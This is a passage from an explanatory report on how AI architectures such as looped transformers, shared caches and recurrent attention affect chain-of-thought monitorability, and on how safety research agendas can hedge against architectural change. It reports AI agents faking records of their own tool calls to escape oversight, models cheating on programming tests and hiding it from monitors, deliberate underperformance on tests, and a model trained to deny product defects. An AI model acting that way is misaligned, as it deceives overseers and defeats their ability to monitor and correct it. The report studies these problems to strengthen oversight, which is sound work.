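For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, and a more careful calculation gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 by hand for the same network and 5,728 with their program. A depth figure therefore means little without the method used to calculate it. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both. Pachocki's comparison had a similar form, but its reference model was GPT-4, whose design is also secret.

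Among open-weight models that reason in text, the researchers found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as the eighth root of compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which would raise depth by about 22% a year and double it every three to four years. By contrast, looping a whole network twice doubles its depth immediately.

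DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 steps to its measured depth over 61 layers. These steps involve no learned parameters and could not contain a hidden plan, so Sheffield and colleagues consider counting them a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that carries a hidden state from token to token. A circuit can compute that state largely in parallel, so the model's depth is only moderately higher than an ordinary transformer's and far below what the formula for recurrent networks would give. The researchers find this design somewhat concerning.

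### Testing the model instead

A no-CoT time horizon measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, whatever its design. Researchers collect tasks, record how long each takes a skilled person, and tell the model to answer immediately. They then find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model solves 80% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 20% of 16-minute tasks, its horizon is four minutes.

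Measuring how much a model can reason without writing comes closer to what an overseer wants to know than measuring its depth, which only limits what the model could do. Two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how well they use it. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of its usual written reasoning in one forward pass without changing its depth. Astra's reported depth is at most twice GPT-4's, yet it could do far more without writing than earlier models. Overseers would probably not have foreseen that from a depth limit.

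However, the measured horizon depends on how researchers test the model. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not try hard when told to answer at once, or may deliberately do badly. Training it on similar tasks first could solve this, but could also teach it abilities it did not have. The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated the tasks behind its ordinary time horizons, it acknowledged that the change slightly altered what it was estimating. Researchers also can't measure a model's horizon until after the developer has paid to train it.

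If the two measures were linked, a developer could predict a model's no-CoT time horizon from its design. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a link in 35 open-weight models. Each doubling of the horizon was associated with either 4.2 times as many parameters or 1.3 times as many layers.

Recent models' horizons are about eight doublings longer with a chain of thought than without one. Going by the layer figure, closing that gap would take only about eight times as many layers (1.3⁸), which makes looping look alarming. Joey Yudelson used this relationship to estimate that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade a monitor in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. He later decided that parameters were the better guide. By that measure, eight doublings would take about 100,000 times as many parameters (4.2⁸), and looping could supply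 only a small part of the increase.

The data probably cannot show which figure to use, because larger models usually also have more layers. By Redwood's trend, a model with 4.2 times as many parameters would be about 1.45 times as deep. The 1.3 may therefore mostly reflect the extra layers that come with a larger model, and be a poor guide to the effect of adding layers alone. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* also warns that the experiments had several confounders, and that repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

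### How much depth is too much

A depth limit is useful only if dangerous reasoning needs more steps than the limit allows. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked experts in circuit complexity about this when the news about Astra broke. The experts had so far agreed that a limit has to be very low to achieve much. Irving called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound", apparently counting layers rather than individual steps.

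The theory behind opaque serial depth gives this objection some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a widely believed conjecture which implies that some problems, including a general form of planning under uncertainty, cannot be solved by circuits whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input's size. With the longest text it accepts, Gemma 3 12B takes in about 490 million numbers, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 29. The model's depth bound is 8,754, about 300 times as much. The conjecture is about how depth must grow as problems get larger, so it does not rule out a good deal of planning within 8,754 steps.

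Fabien Roger had set a much higher threshold in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. Roger counted a model as relying on text if information never passes through more than 100,000 operations in a row without becoming words. Only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications count. A forward pass of GPT-3 has about 400 of them, so a model could run about 250 passes of that size between one word and the next and still count as relying on text.

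In Redwood's units, one pass of GPT-3 is about 8,000 steps, which would put Roger's line at about 2 million. That is more than 100 times the step count of the deepest open-weight model that reasons in text. DiffusionGemma runs at most 48 passes per canvas, so it would stay below the line even if its vectors were unreadable and it had as many layers as GPT-3. Roger proposed the line to settle a forecasting question about whether early transformative AI would think mainly in text, not as a safety limit. Roger also compared it with the brain: if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond, 100,000 steps take 100 seconds, which is enough time for a person to plan a fair amount.

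The post on Astra's architecture sets the danger threshold far below Roger's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked records of their own tool calls, and the post concludes from this that a model might need less hidden reasoning to escape oversight than its author had assumed. The model would only need to think of a way to fake tool calls, not work out a whole plan in one forward pass, and the faked calls could then give it room for more unmonitored thinking. The post suggests that twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough for this, but that 10 or 20 times might be. These are guesses, and nobody has measured how much depth faking tool calls requires.

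### Shared caches

Even a very low limit on loops can fail, depending on how a model reuses stored activations. An ordinary looped transformer keeps a cache of vectors from earlier tokens for attention to read, with a separate set for each loop. During the first loop on a new token, attention can therefore read only what the model had computed about earlier tokens by the same stage.

The paper on Huginn, the looped model from 2025, also describes a way to save memory by letting loops share space in the cache. Suppose a model runs ten loops on each token but has room for only five sets of vectors. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. On the next token, the first loop reads vectors that have already been through five loops. The model processes them through five more and stores the result in the same place, and the token after that continues from there.

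After 1,000 tokens, a chain of reasoning could have passed through about 5,000 loops, even though no token received more than ten. The model would have to keep writing to extend the chain, but the words could be meaningless filler. This contradicts the central claim of the 2025 plan, that information can return to the lower layers only through written text. Sheffield and colleagues agree that such a design's depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A developer who reports only the number of loops per token would leave out most of that depth.

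The same thing would happen if several models passed activations to one another instead of text, because an opaque path could then run through all of them. Depth alone would understate the problem, since many models working in parallel can do far more hidden computation than a single model with an equally long path. For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total FLOP that a group of models can perform without communicating through readable text.

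## How research agendas can hedge against a change of architecture

Researchers can use a depth figure to see that a new design will weaken their tools, but not to decide what to work on before that design exists. Safety researchers have disagreed about that decision since at least 2016. Some study current models and accept that the results may not apply to later ones. Others look for theory that would apply to any AI, or prepare for a kind that nobody has built yet.

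### The case for current methods

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, argued for studying "prosaic" AI, meaning general AI built with known methods and no fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He reasoned that if powerful AI arrived soon, it would more likely be prosaic, and each hour of early safety work would matter more because people would have done less of it.

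Christiano also argued that a wrong guess about architecture does less harm than it seems to. Most alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on the details of architecture. Even if each architecture needed a completely different approach, knowing the right architecture in advance would speed up research by a factor of at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely one. If that probability is 40%, a researcher who assumes the most likely architecture will be right 40% of the time, so perfect foresight would make the work at most 2.5 times as productive.

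This argument has partly held up. Like many others in 2016, Christiano expected reinforcement learning to produce the first superhuman systems, but reward modelling also worked on language models. The plan to read models' chains of thought depends much more on architecture than reward modelling does. The limit on the value of foresight is also less reassuring when the future is harder to guess. If the most likely architecture has only a 5% chance, knowing the right one in advance could make research 20 times as valuable.

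### Theory for any architecture

In *The Plan* (2021), alignment researcher John Wentworth gave nearly the opposite advice. He argued that people understand agency and abstraction too poorly for trial and error on existing models to bring them much closer to safe AI. An approximation that works for one class of neural networks may fail on the next.

Wentworth's example is modularity, the tendency of trained networks and living organisms to divide into fairly separate parts. A researcher could measure modularity in many networks and fit a curve, but the curve would fail once somebody trained a network unlike those in the sample. Someone who knew why modularity arises could check whether the same conditions hold in a new design. Kaplan's scaling law shows the danger of relying on a fitted curve, since it was based on small models and was misleading about large ones.

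In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth guessed that deep learning needed about one more shift as large as the transformer to reach human-level AI. If so, tools that work only on transformers would become obsolete just before the systems that matter most arrived, which made general theory look more urgent.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) explains how to choose a problem without knowing which route to safe AI will succeed. Wentworth imagines many different routes and works on whatever blocks most of them, because that obstacle probably also blocks routes nobody has thought of. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which material would work, but quick prototypes and good ways to measure the fields inside them would have helped with any material.

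Wentworth chose the problem of natural abstraction, which asks what concepts any learning system would form from the same surroundings. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) illustrates it with a box of gas. Collisions between molecules quickly destroy almost all information about their earlier positions and speeds. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume help anyone predict what the gas will do. This is a fact about gas, so a person and a superintelligence with a completely different design would both do best to track those three quantities.

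If many concepts work this way, researchers could look for them in any network and would have a principled way to choose which units to interpret. Wentworth thinks neurons appear to have several meanings because researchers picked the neuron as their unit instead of finding out which units the network uses. The later problem of autoencoder features splitting into smaller ones fits his explanation.

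The programme's weakness is its slow pace. In 2021 Wentworth expected the field to have a workable paradigm in about five years. The 2025 update reports mathematical results on which information survives over long distances, but describes the search for the next step as wide open. One reader who commented on the update thought the theory was too broad for the few examples behind it, and argued that some concepts, such as love and humour, depend on the architecture of the mind that holds them. The second objection is serious because a theory that works for gases but not for human values would leave out much of what alignment needs.

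An agenda can also address neural networks without assuming a particular architecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to estimate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, covers any architecture. The conjecture is roughly that one can estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its structure at least as accurately as by running it on many inputs, using the same amount of computation.

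### Preparing for a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, expects a larger change of architecture. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers improve them, and that another kind of learning algorithm will. Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex. The new AI would learn by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world, which would make it more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and Atari games, than like a language model. If Byrnes is right, the forecast behind the agendas of 2016 was premature, and some of the problems they set out to solve will return in full.

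In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that the good behaviour of language models is little evidence of how a system that learned only from reward would behave. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, and it picks up human habits in the process. Byrnes gives a partly made-up example in which a model with random parameters would produce a difficult proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with a probability of 0.1%, and a fully trained one with a probability of 30%. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability increased. A system that learned only from reward would start without human habits.

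Byrnes also expects amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, to help little with the new kind of AI. Evidence from today's models could go out of date even without a new kind. Byrnes acknowledges that the role of reinforcement learning might grow until imitation no longer explains most of what language models can do.

The argument matters in practice because Byrnes expects so little warning. Byrnes guesses that once the new approach did anything impressive, superintelligence would take at most 30 more person-years of research, and that about one gaming graphics chip might be enough to train a human-level AI. Researchers who waited for the new architecture before starting work would have two years at most.

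Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could still be undiscovered, because even simple ideas can take a long time to find. Wheels on suitcases did, and researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Byrnes also predicted that language models would help find the new paradigm only in the way ordinary research software does. That prediction looks less safe if METR is right that help from AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

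A reader of an earlier post by Byrnes, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, objected that "language models or not" is too coarse a division. A transformer might succeed by learning from something other than text, or a text predictor might succeed with another architecture. The difference matters for safety work because interpretability tools made for transformers might still work after the first change, while the reassuring evidence from imitation would no longer apply. The reverse might be true after the second change.

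### A worked choice

The three positions differ mainly on how likely current architectures are to last and how much of today's work would survive if they are replaced. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these two estimates interact.

| | Architecture lasts | Architecture changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda tied to the architecture | 10 | 2 |
| General agenda | 5 | 5 |

If p is the probability that the architecture lasts until people need the results, the tied agenda is worth:

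10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

This is more than 5 when p is above 37.5%, so a researcher can think that a change is more likely than not and still be right to choose the tied agenda.

Whether the tied agenda is better depends heavily on how much its work would be worth after a change of architecture. If it would be worth nothing, p, the probability that the architecture lasts, has to exceed 50%. If it would be worth 4, a p of 17% is enough. The general agenda's value of 5 may also be too high, because theory can fail to produce anything. With an even chance of success, its expected value is 2.5, and the tied agenda is better whenever p is above about 6%.

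The better choice of agenda also depends on how soon people can use the results. If the architecture has a 10% chance of changing each year, it has a 39% chance of lasting nine years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. The agenda tied to that architecture is then the better choice if people can use its results within nine years. If the annual chance of change is 25%, the limit is three years.

The sum treats the choice as all or nothing, but the first researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth. Suppose the value of each agenda grows with the square root of the money spent on it. The best share of a fixed budget for the tied agenda is then:

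(2 + 8p)² / ((2 + 8p)² + 25)

| Probability that the architecture lasts | Best share for the tied agenda |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 37.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 77% |

Even a funder who is nearly certain that the architecture will last should then spend almost a quarter of the budget on general work. This makes Byrnes's position easier to understand. Byrnes notes that most alignment researchers already do safety work on language models, and does not object to that work.

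The sum also leaves out how useful tied research is before any change in architecture. A monitor that catches an agent cheating this year is useful even if it stops working next year, and the experience may help researchers build its successor. Finally, p is not fixed, because developers decide which architectures to build, and a safety method that works well on one design gives them a reason to keep it.

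### Testing tools on other architectures

The hedge that takes the least effort is to find out early which tools would still work on a different architecture. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three methods from transformer research to Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent designs that pass a hidden state from token to token.

- **Steering.** Researchers compare a model's activations on texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, then add the difference to the activations to make the behaviour more or less likely.
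- **Reading predictions early.** A small trained translator converts the activations of a middle layer into a guess at the next token, which shows how the prediction develops from layer to layer.
- **Recovering hidden knowledge.** The researchers trained models to give false answers in certain contexts, then looked for the true answer in the activations.

Most of these techniques worked on the recurrent models, and the researchers improved some of them by also using the hidden state. The techniques needed little change because each requires only a vector at each layer and examples to compare. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that most of the features sparse autoencoders extract from a transformer have close matches in a Mamba model. The Mamba model also had a circuit much like the induction heads of transformers, except that it stored information about each token one position later. This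 is better evidence for universality than Olah's team had in 2020, when it hoped that different networks would learn similar features.

Other tools have transferred less well. Mixture-of-experts models kept the shared vector that autoencoders read, but their routers made gradient-based estimates unreliable. Methods that depend on smooth behaviour, a fixed set of neurons or a limited number of steps seem more likely to fail when the architecture changes than methods that only read a vector.

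A transfer test can therefore help to estimate how much value an agenda would keep after a change (the 2 in the worked sum). It needs only small open models, so researchers can run it before a new design reaches the frontier. It is much less informative about the change Byrnes expects. Mamba and RWKV have a different structure from transformers, but they also learned to predict human text, so similar training could explain most of the similar features.

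### Building networks that stay readable

Safety researchers can also try to influence what developers build. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried a small change in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the activation function in the feed-forward block with one that makes neurons compete:

output = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the list x into positive shares that add up to one. In a layer of four neurons, if one has a value of 4 and the others are zero, it keeps about 95% of its value. If all four have a value of 4, each keeps only a quarter. The layer therefore favours a few strongly active neurons over many moderately active ones, which discourages superposition.

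The share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to 60%. On its own, the change made the models worse at predicting text. An extra normalisation step restored their performance, but it also let small activations carry information again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the design had made some features clearer by hiding others more deeply, so the gain in interpretability may have been partly illusory.

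In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed everything the model did not need for a set of simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well.

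One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. A person can follow every connection the model uses to do this. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so if that ratio held at its size, a readable equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger sparse models balanced ability and readability better, but the team had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. No company would sell such a model in place of its best one. The method could still help if researchers can use small sparse networks to explain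 parts of ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on this.

Other proposals aim to make a model's reasoning readable instead of its circuits. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* suggests teaching an already trained model to stop its forward pass early on tokens that are easy to predict. The proposers expect that the model, with less hidden computation available, would write out more of its reasoning. This is nearly the reverse of looping, and it has the same commercial problem as Lanham's 2022 suggestion of using fewer layers, because longer text costs more to generate.

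Frontier Model Forum members have endorsed the principle behind such work, but mainly when it means giving up only a little capability. The association's example is a developer that rejects a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The reported use of looping in Astra suggests that companies may not give up a large gain.

### Training a model to stay monitorable

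If developers won't give up a better architecture, they may be able to use training to keep models monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, describes a method that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the answer. The method doesn't need examples of bad behaviour or feedback from a monitor.

For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The method then measures how probable the model would find each answer after each of the chains of thought. The reward for one pair is:

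reward = [ln P(answer, given its own reasoning) − ln (average P(answer) over all the reasoning texts)] / length of the answer

Suppose there are four samples of reasoning, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 whichever reasoning the model reads, the reward is zero, and reading the reasoning doesn't help a monitor predict the answer.

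The reward estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Wentworth's 2023 post uses it as an example of a concept that holds up under pressure. An engineer might ensure that the radio signal leaking from a secure device has no correlation with the data inside, but a clever adversary could still recover the data through subtler statistics. If the mutual information is zero, no adversary can recover anything. The training method doesn't come with this guarantee because it only estimates mutual information from a few samples and the model's own probabilities.

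A model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in its reasoning. To discourage this, the method penalises the model for changing which answers it draws from a given text. It also stops rewarding differences among chains of thought that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the worst ones.

The researchers tried to repair three kinds of damage. One came from training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which saves money but can remove steps that a monitor needs. A language model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4.

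| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The recovery may have been largest on science questions because the training used only those. Rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well in this experiment, so the more elaborate method added little.

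It made a much larger difference for a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor. Cheating fell from 86% of answers to 27%, and the share of cheats that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. These figures imply that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of answers to 17%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for longer reasoning, the monitor caught 3.9% of cheats.

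The remaining experiment used a model trained on invented documents about a company hiding product defects and monitoring its AI's reasoning. The model learned to deny the defects and to conceal why. After the new training, it denied them in 25% of relevant cases instead of 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials instead of 40%.

Models that had not been deliberately damaged improved too. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting whether a 7-billion-parameter model would answer safely rose from 64% to 75%. A linear probe on the model's activations also improved, from 71% to 80%. The reasoning became shorter, so extra text does not explain the monitor's improvement.

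The method is useful as a hedge because it does not rely on layers, experts or loops. It needs only a model that writes text before answering and can assign probabilities to its answers. But the experiments used only dense and mixture-of-experts transformers, and nobody knows whether the gains would persist after further training or under deliberate evasion. Anwar and colleagues cite Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model that generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. The method is also harder to apply to agents that take many steps, which overseers most want to monitor, because scoring alternative continuations then takes much more compute.

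Developers cannot rely on ordinary reinforcement learning to do the same job. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, because some models learned to hide their reasoning while others kept it readable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that improvements early in this training depend strongly on the data, especially its variety and whether it includes practice in following instructions. A developer could therefore lose the benefit by changing the data, even if the architecture stayed the same.

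Another risk is that a model learns to satisfy one particular monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three training methods and makes this problem easier to detect by scoring each model with monitors from three developers.

### Making developers disclose changes

All these hedges work better when the public learns of a change in architecture earlier than it learned of Astra's reported design. Nine days after The Information's story, Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which asks AI companies for three things.

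1. **Reports on architecture.** Companies would regularly publish the range of opaque serial depth across their models, or equivalent information, after an outside party had verified it. They would also ideally disclose whether their AI systems exchange activations or store them in shared memories.
2. **Evidence about monitorability.** Companies would publish what they know, and outside experts would see the full results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.
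3. **A written policy.** Each company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would change its mind, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier, including prototypes the company uses only internally. Redwood reasons that a company can abandon a design more easily early on. Outside experts would also have time to adapt their tools before the design reached customers.

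Redwood suggests tests in which researchers first ask a model to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Some training is needed because a model might deliberately do badly if it were only prompted. Researchers would also examine real misbehaviour for the largest steps of reasoning that the model never wrote down.

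The obvious objection is that companies would have to reveal trade secrets. Redwood concedes that its plan would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies this. To limit the exposure, the plan would let the outside party interview employees instead of requiring it to see the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements to it. Companies could also report only relative depth. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 suggests that at least one developer is willing to reveal that much.

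Competition is a harder obstacle to disclosure. If a company reported that its best prototype had 20 times the usual depth, safety researchers would have a warning, but rivals would also learn that the approach works. A company that disclosed such a change while others stayed silent could lose its lead without slowing anyone down. A disclosure rule for all leading developers would remove part of this disadvantage.

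The EU has gone some way towards such a rule with its code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Constantin reports that, under the code, signatories submit to the AI Office the kind of monitorability report that the 2025 position paper requested. Filing reports with a regulator protects secrets better than publishing them does, but it gives outside researchers less warning.

Pressure for stronger duties grew after the attacks by AI agents in 2026. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not make their systems more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise them.

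The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, because public attention could push companies to train that reasoning to look good. Redwood's plan mostly avoids this problem, since it asks for measurements and verified claims. Neither plan would help much if Byrnes is right, because the new paradigm could come from a small group working with toy models that no reporting rule covers.

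### Betting on architectures

People who make a public bet have to say what they expect and when. In 2022, the machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether a "transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet against it.

Frankle looks very likely to win the bet, which ends in less than a month. The leading models with published designs are transformers, and a looped transformer would presumably count as transformer-like. Yet since 2022 developers have largely switched to mixture-of-experts models, made long reasoning standard and begun to loop layers. Someone who correctly predicted the outcome in 2022 would have learned almost nothing about whether neuron-level tools or chain-of-thought monitoring would keep working.

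Byrnes's forecast has a different weakness. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that people would find out "quite soon" whether language models could reach superintelligence. In a June 2026 note added to the older post, Byrnes regretted using the word "plateau". Language models might keep improving at some things, as chess engines do, and still never acquire the abilities that matter most. This may be true, but no near-term result could count against it without a list of those abilities and a date.

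A more useful bet would be about the feature a plan depends on. Researchers who rely on readable reasoning could bet on whether, by the end of 2028, any of the five most capable public models will have more than ten times the opaque serial depth of GPT-3. Those who study experts and routers could bet on whether most leading open models will still use them. A funder could ask each applicant for the probability of one such outcome and compare it with the probability at which the project would be worth no more than a general one.
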